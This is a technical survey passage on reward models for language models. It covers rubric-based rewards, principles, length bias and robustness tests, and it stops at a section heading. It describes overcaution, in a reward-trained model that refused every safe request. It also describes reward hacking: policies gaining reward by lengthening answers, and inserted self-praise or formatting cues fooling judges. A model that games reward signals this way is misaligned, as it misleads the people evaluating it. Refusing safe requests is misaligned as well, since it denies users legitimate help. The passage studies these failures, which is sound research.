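Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training question its own rubric. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, usually with a reference answer as a guide, and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge then decides whether an answer meets each criterion. With c = 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and c = 0 otherwise, the reward is

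(w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The researchers phrased the pitfall criteria so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

One of their examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (use the formula, recommend about 150), three important ones (explain the partial dose, show the working, use the patient's data), an optional criterion and a pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3.

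A reply that recommends 150 units, explains why and warns of the risk, but shows no calculation, scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 5.3 = 0.49. Another reply calculates 780 units from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it. If the judge accepts its working, it scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 5.3 = 0.45. The dangerous answer scores almost as high as the safe one because a weighted sum lets good working make up for a bad dose.

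Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
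| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics raised scores by 8.1 points when a reference answer was available for grading and by 4.2 points when it was not. HealthBench grades answers by rubric, which may favour a model trained on rubrics, but accuracy also rose on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, with a relative gain of up to 7% over using a judge without a rubric. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on preference pairs.

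By 2026 much of the work on rubrics concerned how to obtain and combine them. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers images as well as text, a language model writes a rubric from a preference pair, and a verifier checks whether the rubric reproduces the original label. The researchers revise or discard rubrics that fail. *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents and grades a whole sequence of actions instead of one answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers also add rubrics where a program can check the final answer, for example to penalize bad mathematical reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

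Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to giving each criterion a fixed number of points. Under the weights above, one essential criterion is worth as much as an important one plus an optional one, so very different answers can get the same score. Fixed points also don't reflect how well a criterion separates the answers being compared. Most of these systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A criterion that every sampled answer meets adds the same amount to each score, so the model learns nothing from it.

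Their replacement comes from the theory of exams, where some questions distinguish strong students from weak ones better than others do. In its standard two-parameter form, the probability that an answer of quality q meets criterion j is

σ( aⱼ × (q − bⱼ) )

where bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad. The reward is an estimate of q from the whole pattern of verdicts. In this form the estimate still depends on a weighted sum of the verdicts, but the weights are the a values, which come from data and not from a person's view of what is important. With a 4-billion-parameter model, Yazdani and colleagues report an average gain of 1.7 points over GRPO on four sets of medical, scientific and general questions. The method assumes that meeting a criterion is never a sign of lower quality.

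### Changing the principles

If a reward model uses its principles, changing them should move its scores in the intended direction. Sun and colleagues gave one reward model different principles and measured how often it chose the better answer on public preference pairs. For the last column, they inserted a sentence, apparently into the worse answer of each pair, praising that answer as "helpful, natural, accurate, and safe".

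| Principles supplied | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reward model) | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| Be helpful | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| Be harmless | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| Don't comment on your own answer | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |

The first two sets of principles each moved accuracy in the right direction, but mostly by making the model worse at the other task. Neither beat the ordinary reward model by as much as one point on its own task.

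In the self-praise column, adding one principle raised accuracy from about 17% to 90%, the clearest success. This was higher than the model's accuracy on the unaltered pairs, so the model was recognizing the inserted sentence rather than judging the answers better. Before the change, self-praise had misled the model with principles far more often than the ordinary model, probably because the inserted sentence repeats the vocabulary of the principles, much as a keyword-stuffed web page repeats the words of a query.

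Training a language model against the changed scores had much smaller effects. Sun and colleagues did separate runs with principles for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each run raised the matching score by 0.02 or 0.03 on a test of 221 comparisons. The test is split into four categories, so each gain amounts to one or two comparisons.

Yu and colleagues studied how the wording of a principle affects accuracy, using pairs of a short, correct answer and a long, well-formatted, incorrect one. The principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" did worse than the almost empty "Good responses are preferred". A longer principle that ranked the goals did best. Accuracy was 82.5% with instructions to consider only correctness, and 81.6% with instructions to consider length only when correctness is equal.

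Yu and colleagues conclude that clear priorities and structured rules make better principles. Their experiment supports the claim about priorities, but it can't show that structure helps by itself, because the structured version also states that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one, and the test pairs were built on that same contrast. The poor result for a principle that gave length and accuracy equal importance isn't a failure, since one answer in each pair is accurate, the other is longer, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them. Yu and colleagues did not examine how subtler changes in phrasing affect the scores.

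Bai and colleagues also reworded some of their principles after training produced an assistant that was too harsh or added stock phrases of comfort. The new wording discouraged accusatory answers and seemed to help. They also report that drawing on 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one throughout. They give no measurements for either claim.

Others removed principles, or parts of them, and measured the result.

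| System | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything | Remove principles from training and scoring | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Stop the model writing principles | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Keep only essential criteria | 37.2% | 34.9% |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Remove pitfalls | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Remove the importance labels | 37.2% | 38.8% |
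| Rule-based rewards, smaller model | Replace fitted weights with hand-set ones | 94.1% | 93.1% |

The largest drop is the least informative, because the correct ranking in the RewardAnything data depends on the principle, and a model without the principle was bound to do worse.

Removing the pitfalls and importance labels from the rubrics did no harm, which is more surprising, since they were meant to keep serious errors from counting the same as small ones. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model is poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make, so the pitfalls it wrote were too vague to catch them. The differences in score with and without these parts are also small compared with the noise, since apparently the same set-up scored 35.9% in one of their experiments and 37.2% in another.

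The quality of the principles matters more than having some. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write principles before judging, its accuracy on difficult chat questions went from 76.1% to 75.9%. It reached 77.8% with only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, but selecting those required the right answers, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic result. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. The remedy was to train with both helpful and misleading rubrics, after which an 8-billion-parameter model did as well as one using rubrics from a model four times its size.

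### Principles against plain preference labels

Few experiments test whether principles beat preference labels on equal data. The best is from Liu and colleagues, who trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model from the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM, on all the training data that this kind of model could use.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | DeepSeek-GRM, one run | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with filter |
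|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% | 90.4% |
| PPE Preference | 68.3% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Average | 68.6% | 69.9% | 72.8% |

The ordinary model won on two of the four benchmarks, even against 32 runs of DeepSeek-GRM. Its lead was largest on PPE Correctness, where a program can verify the better answer. DeepSeek-GRM's average from a single run was higher only because of RMB, and without that benchmark the ordinary model would lead by 72.2% to 70.2%. When Liu and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-GRM from writing principles, its average fell below the ordinary model's. Principles therefore helped this kind of reward model, but they did not make it better than plain labels on every benchmark. DeepSeek-GRM also takes more compute to run, since it writes an explanation for every verdict.

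Mu and colleagues cut the human safety labels to 518 answers, the same number they had labelled for the rules. For a smaller language model, F1 was 81.5% with these labels and 94.1% with the rules. They caution that this is not a direct comparison, because different people labelled the two sets. The rule-based method also benefited from about 27,000 generated answers and a detailed written policy.

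The researchers' full set of human labels shows how a principle can be lost when it is turned into preference pairs. The first model they trained on those labels refused every safe request in their test. The annotators had followed their instructions, but only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among the low-rated answers, so the reward model's training data contained hardly any evidence that refusing safe requests was wrong. The researchers had to add examples of bad refusals by hand. A rule that penalizes refusing a safe request applies to every such refusal, however rare they are in the data.

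Equal data is also hard to define. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rubric's preference between two answers can be worked out from the criteria each one meets, but not the reverse. A rubric with seven criteria yields 14 verdicts on a pair of answers, while a preference label yields one. In all the rubric systems described here, a language model produces the extra verdicts.

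### How principles differ from retrieval constraints

Principles cover much more than the retrieval constraints do. TFC1 concerns how often a word occurs, while a principle can concern whether a refusal is empathetic or a first dose is safe. But most principles, unlike TFC1, don't specify when they apply.

Some newer systems have restored conditions to their principles. Mu and colleagues' rules depend on the type of request, so a refusal is ideal for one prompt and unacceptable for another. A rubric written for one question has the narrowest possible condition, and Gunjal and colleagues found that such rubrics did better than a fixed list of generic criteria for all questions. The best principle in Yu and colleagues' wording experiment favours detail only when both answers are correct, just as TFC1 applies only when documents are of equal length. Developers still have to settle clashes between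 principles that no condition anticipates, a larger problem that retrieval researchers also faced.

Some properties of these systems can still be proved with algebra. Every weight in the weighted rubric is positive, so meeting one more criterion always raises the score if the other verdicts stay the same. This proof is as good as the one that BM25 satisfies TFC1, but it covers the judge's verdicts and not the answers. Whether an answer "explains" a partial dose is a matter of interpretation. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

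A reward based on written rules can fail because the judge applies them inaccurately. Mu and colleagues measured how accurately models of four sizes graded their propositions, which are simpler than most rubric criteria. The smallest model was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. With the smallest model as the judge, the reward would barely reflect the rules, even though its formula would be the same.

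OpenAI's system adds the helpfulness score to the rules, and that score can outweigh them, so even perfect verdicts would not guarantee the intended order. Mu and colleagues therefore tested the total reward as Rennings and colleagues had tested neural rankers. Using held-out prompts with one ideal answer and several flawed ones, they counted how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer first. Adding the rules greatly reduced these errors for every type of request.

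In one version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating. Even the limited proof doesn't apply to this version, because meeting another criterion isn't guaranteed to raise the score. It still trained better models than the weighted sum, perhaps because a judge that considers all the criteria together can decide that a dangerous dose is unacceptable however good the reasoning is.

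## Length bias and controlled tests of reward models, 2023 to 2026

Reward models, like ranking functions, need a safeguard against rewarding length for its own sake. If a reward model favours length, a language model in training can score higher just by writing more.

### How much of the gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter language models with reward models built from three sets of preference pairs. They grouped the answers by length into bands of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Length accounts for almost none of the gain within a band, so they attributed the rest of the total gain to longer answers.

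| Preference pairs | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain from length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, labelled by people | 100, 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange, labelled by upvotes | 203, 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, labelled automatically | 59, 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

The 98% figure is uncertain because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both before and after training. When Singhal and colleagues kept the model closer to its starting point, the share was 85%. The Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit, so they could not get much longer.

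The win rates show how often simulated annotators, which are language models acting as judges, preferred the trained model to the untrained one. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula

1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer gets 0.5, whatever it contains. This formula did about as well as the reward models.

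A preference for long answers among the annotators can be at most part of the explanation. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. The longest of eight answers from the untrained model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training also penalized the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and without that penalty its win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so the model learns to write more descriptive answers.

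### Removing length from a benchmark

Length also distorted the tests that developers used to compare language models. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and an LLM judge estimates how often the model wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

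They corrected for this with a regression, which models the probability that the judge prefers the tested model as

σ( m + φ × tanh(D / s) + q )

Here m is the difference in quality between the two models, and q adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. D is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the effect of length levels off, much as the effect of repeated words does in BM25. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set D to zero and recalculated the win rate.

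Suppose φ is 1 and two models are equally good, so m and q are zero. If one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation, the judge prefers them 68% of the time, and if they are longer by three, only 73%. The corrected win rate is 50% in both cases.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

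A developer could game a correction for length by truncating answers that the model was going to lose anyway, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues penalized large values of φ, the weight on length, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length.

### Length in current reward models and judges

Length still affects newer reward models, but not always in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. For each question they produced a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer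 is concise or wordy.

None of the five reward models reliably preferred correct answers regardless of length. The oldest, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance at choosing concise correct answers over wrong ones, but it usually chose the correct answers when they were wordy. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, but did not retrain a model to confirm it.

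The direction of length bias also depends on the test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, was among the models that penalized wordy mathematics. But on the varied questions in RewardBench 2, its scores rose with length (rank correlation 0.27). Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better.

LLM judges differ in the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs, each containing an answer and an expanded version with no new facts. Three clearly favoured the expansions, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the originals, at −0.12. All four could also recognize missing content, choosing a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which covers judges of images and text, wordiness influenced the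 judges more than the order of the answers did.

Length bias still affects training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO training raised the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. The size of the reward model may matter. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores through longer answers, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable.

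### Penalties for length

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2023, and on two of their three datasets training failed to raise the reward. On the third, the average answer shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but the model lost 56% of its comparisons with one trained normally.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, looked for side effects. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward

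R − λ × tokens / 100

where R is the ordinary reward model's score. They ran each setting four times. The table compares no penalty with the largest.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

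The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. A likely reason is that hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" use tokens, and reward models tend to score them lower anyway. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that shorter answers alone do not prove that a correction worked.

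A per-token penalty has no upper limit, so it can also cause the error that LNC2 and LB2 address. Suppose a correct answer leads a wrong one by 10 points before the penalty. With λ = 8, the correct answer loses if it is more than 125 tokens longer. Even before Lv and Zhai's repair, BM25 penalized length less severely, since a match in a very long document never lowered the score.

Two remedies limit the damage. One caps the effect of length, as tanh does in the AlpacaEval regression. The other rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested the second on reasoning models. This gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than rewarding brevity everywhere, because a short wrong answer no longer received about as much reward as a long correct one. The method requires a way to check correctness, which many open-ended questions don't have.

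*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers. With this method, Qwen3-8B's benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer stayed almost the same length, at 1,178 tokens.

### Separate scores, fitted curves and balanced data

Another approach is to have a reward model score quality and length separately, so that developers can ignore the length score. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined a 340-billion-parameter Nvidia model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores distinguished good answers from bad ones on safety questions, where good and bad answers are very different. On mathematics and code, the correctness scores of good and bad answers largely overlapped, so ignoring the verbosity score would be little help there.

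Developers can also estimate how much reward comes from length and subtract it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) models the relationship between length and reward as a curve instead of a straight line. *CoLD* (2025), which applies to models that grade steps in mathematical reasoning, combines a length penalty with a learned estimate of how much reward comes from wordy style.

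Lamparth and colleagues re-tested one such correction, a curve-fitting method by Huang and colleagues, on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval questions pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics, all five corrected models favoured longer answers.

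The mismatch arises because questions differ. A request for an essay gets longer answers than a request for a date, and those answers may also score higher for reasons unrelated to length. Fitting one curve to all questions counts that difference in scores as length bias. The correction then subtracts it even when comparing answers to the same question, where it doesn't apply, and these are the comparisons that matter for training.

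Fein and colleagues instead removed length from the reward model's internal representations. They averaged the representations of wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and took the result as the direction that represents length. They then removed the component along that direction from every answer's representation before the model computed its score. Among answers to the same mathematics question, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, accuracy barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

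The third approach changes the training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. In a separate experiment, they added pairs that rank a question's losing answer above the winning answer to a different question. These resemble the relevance pairs that Rosset and colleagues used. The table gives each reward model's correlation with length, then its accuracy.

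| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.72, 61.5% | 0.55, 70.0% | 0.67, 80.0% |
| Balanced for length | −0.13, 52.6% | −0.09, 61.9% | 0.62, 73.1% |
| Pairs from other questions added | 0.35, 62.5% | 0.37, 72.6% | 0.43, 80.0% |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on two datasets but left the WebGPT model barely better than guessing. Some accuracy loss was inevitable because the test labels also favour longer answers. The added pairs roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two datasets, without reducing accuracy.

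With balanced data, the language model's answers on Stack Exchange averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and they won 57% of comparisons with the normally trained model's answers. On RLCD, they won only 44%.

### Tests that change one property

A correlation between score and length can't show whether a reward model rewards the extra words or what they convey. Controlled tests therefore compare two answers that differ in one chosen respect, as MacAvaney and colleagues did with documents in *ABNIRML*.

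RM-Bench varies the correctness and style of answers independently. For its chat questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then inserted factual errors, which human annotators checked. In one example, the error was to say that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer wrong one 4.66.

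Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. "Normal" accuracy is measured on comparisons between answers in the same style. In "easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" ones the wrong answer does.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
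| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

On RM-Bench, Skywork's model had the best average of nearly 40 reward models, yet did worse than guessing when the wrong answer looked more impressive. SOLAR, by contrast, did best when the correct answer was the plainer one, so it may penalize elaborate answers too much. However, RM-Bench does not hold everything else fixed. The concise answers are summaries, so they omit content as well as words. For mathematics and code, the right and wrong answers are separate attempts at the problem and can differ in many ways.

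Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one property, then rewrite the result back to normal. They compared the two rewritten versions so that traces of the rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per property. Their judgments matter because an exaggerated answer is sometimes better.

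The models preferred list formatting 89.5% of the time, the highest rate reported, but people preferred it nearly as often, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of pairs, which is worse than chance. LLM judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

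The length result is less clear, because the longer answers in some pairs may have added information instead of padding. Models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, but the paper's example of a padded answer about exercise adds specific advice, such as jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on new pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labelled as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness and jargon, and by only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not been favouring lists or flattery more than people did, so the training overcorrected them. A developer should first measure human preferences, then correct only the difference between those and the model's.

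### Rewording, hedging and changes to the question

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench questions and answers, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and meaningless phrases such as "and true is true". Most edits change both answers in the same way, so the better answer should still score higher. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, correct answers always presented the result in one format and wrong answers in another. Swapping the formats cut one leading model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that the model had partly learned to judge answers by their format.

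To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues trained it to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The loss is

(r(answer) − s)² + α × (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

where s is the score in the training data and α sets the weight of the second part.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training, original | Ordinary training, edited | Paraphrase training, original | Paraphrase training, edited |
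|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The new model did worse on the original questions and better on the edited ones, except in safety, where it did worse on both. The training used only paraphrases but also helped against other edits. Outside the safety questions, paraphrasing was one of the milder edits, lowering the ordinary model's score by 5 to 7 points. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also found that reward models' preferences persisted when a language model reworded the answers.

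Fein and colleagues tested hedging with a requirement that closely resembles a retrieval constraint. If a reward model can answer the question itself, its scores should follow the order

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

They made the hedged versions by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five reward models broke the last inequality and preferred confidently stated wrong answers. Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the internal direction for hedging, as they had done for length, reduced the bias in every model.

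That method failed to correct the reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions the models could answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Deleting the direction for agreement also made the models agree less when the user was right.

Retrieval constraints assume that the score depends on the query. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) questions this assumption for reward models that grade reasoning. Removing the question changed their scores little, while removing steps from the answer changed them a lot. These models may be scoring whether the answer is internally consistent more than whether it answers the question.

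### Whether test scores predict training results

Developers want benchmarks to predict which reward model will train the best language model. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the results of training on mathematics, code and safety tasks, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07). The correlation for RewardBench was 0.21 (p = 0.51). RM-Bench seems to predict training results better, but the comparison used only four reward models and neither correlation is statistically significant.

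Later results suggest that a reward model can be good at selecting answers but poor for training a language model. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), its scores are a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but a high score is not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks were each used to train the same language model. With one, the language model kept improving. With the other, its performance collapsed even though the reward kept rising.

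Wu and colleagues found some direct evidence that robustness helps. They used their paraphrase-trained reward model and an ordinary one to pick the best of 64 answers, either as final outputs or as data for further training. An LLM judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of cases.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test using a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias to another property or made answers worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same, and only the starting language model changes. Every test score is then identical, but training produces different outcomes. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

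A survey of 30 published corrections for reward model bias found that none came with all the evidence needed to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. It recommends using the corrected reward model to select answers or to run a short training session, with at least two starting models, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as quality.

### The retrieval constraints translated for answers

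None of these studies was designed to test the retrieval constraints on reward models, so the translations below are inferences. A translated requirement is "tested" if an experiment bears directly on it and "untested" if only the inference supports it.

| Constraint | Translation for answers | Carries over? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1: more occurrences of a query word | Of two equally long answers, the one with more correct and relevant content scores higher | Yes, for content but not for words | Partly tested: the top model on RM-Bench chose correctly in 75% of same-style pairs |
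| TFC2: diminishing returns | Each further example of the same point adds less | Yes | Untested |
| TFC3: cover different query words | Covering each part of the question beats repeating one part | Yes | Partly tested: judges prefer complete answers to truncated ones |
| TDC: favour the rarer word | Specific content counts for more than general content | Loosely | Tested: reward models often favour vague answers that people don't |
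| LNC1: no gain from words outside the query | Irrelevant padding never raises the score | Yes | Tested with empty elaboration: three LLM judges broke it |
| LNC2: no loss from copying the text | Giving the same answer twice never lowers the score | No, it should lower the score | Untested |
| TF-LNC: a query word is worth its extra length | Adding a correct point that the question calls for raises the score | Yes | Partly tested, with the same truncated answers |
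| LB1: a word added to the query favours the document that contains it | If two answers tie and the question gains a part that only one covers, that answer wins | Yes | Untested |
| LB2: a first occurrence beats a repeat | A new required point beats a repeated one, however long the answer is | Yes | Untested |
| STMC1: related words count | Rewording an answer leaves its score about the same | Yes, in a stricter form | Tested: paraphrasing changes some rankings |
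| Proximity: query words close together | None | No | None |

LNC1 applies more cleanly to reward models than to search. Na objected that extra words in a document often add information, but padding by definition does not. Truthful additions are harder to classify. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the reward model scored "Rome" highest among answers to "What is the capital of Italy?", and adding that Rome is also known as the Eternal City lowered the score. That is reasonable for a question with a one-word answer, though the same kind of detail might improve a travel guide.

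LNC2 fails because a person has to read the whole answer, so a second copy wastes their time. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) builds the opposite rule into training. Its judge treats as duplicates any point the answer has already made in other words and any summary that only repeats earlier points. But LNC2's purpose of limiting the penalty for length still applies. A long correct answer should not lose to a short wrong one, as happened with several of the newer reward models Fein and colleagues tested.

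The evidence on coverage is incomplete because a truncated answer is also shorter, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass a test that uses truncated answers. Judges also appear to have trouble with harder cases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes graders that gave full credit to answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers, raises the concern that automated judges overlook harmful omissions.

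A direct test of TFC3 and LB2 would take an answer that covers two parts of a question and replace what it says about the second with an equally long restatement of what it says about the first. Appending a copy of an answer to the original would test the reversed LNC2, and this edit doesn't require a language model.

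## When constraints cannot all hold, 2002 to 2026

Some constraints create trade-offs in particular cases, but a well-designed function can still satisfy all of them. When constraints contradict each other, no function can satisfy them all, so someone has to drop or weaken at least one.

The ranking constraints from 2004 are compatible. To prove this, one only has to find a function that obeys them all, and if every IDF is positive, this one obeys all six:

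ln(1 + the sum of IDF × TF over the query words)

The logarithm makes each additional occurrence of a query word add less to the score, and because the formula ignores length, neither padding nor copying a document can break LNC1 or LNC2. The formula would rank documents badly, but it shows that the constraints can all hold together. BM25 with the repaired IDF likewise satisfies the seven constraints of 2011. The original TDC contradicted the rule about covering both query words, and Fang and colleagues removed the contradiction by rewriting TDC.

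Compatible requirements can still conflict in training. In Rosset and colleagues' work, the training pairs for truthfulness undid the effect of the pairs for groundedness. More data fixed that conflict, but it could not have fixed a contradiction between the requirements themselves.

### Three axioms for grouping

The best-known contradiction of this kind comes from clustering, the task of sorting items into groups by similarity. A clustering function takes the distance between each pair of items and returns the groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no such function can satisfy all of three plausible axioms at once. Fang, Tao and Zhai cite the paper as a model for their own work.

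| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged. |
| Richness | Every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances. |
| Consistency | If items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same. |

To see why they conflict, suppose a function satisfies all three, and take three web pages. By richness, some distances put each page in its own group, say 4, 4 and 4, and others put all the pages in one group, say 1, 1 and 2. Multiplying the second set by 4 gives 4, 4 and 8, and by scale invariance the pages stay together. But increasing the third distance in the first set from 4 to 8 also gives 4, 4 and 8. This only moves apart two pages in different groups, so by consistency each page must stay in its own group, which is a contradiction.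 The argument works for any starting distances, because a large enough multiplier makes every distance in the second set at least as large as its counterpart in the first.

Any two of the axioms can hold together. Linking pages that are closer than a fixed distance fails only scale invariance. Linking pages that are closer than 90% of the largest distance fails only consistency. Merging the closest groups until a chosen number remain fails only richness. All three methods are reasonable, so clustering is still workable, but a designer has to give up one of the axioms.

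### Eight axioms for diverse results

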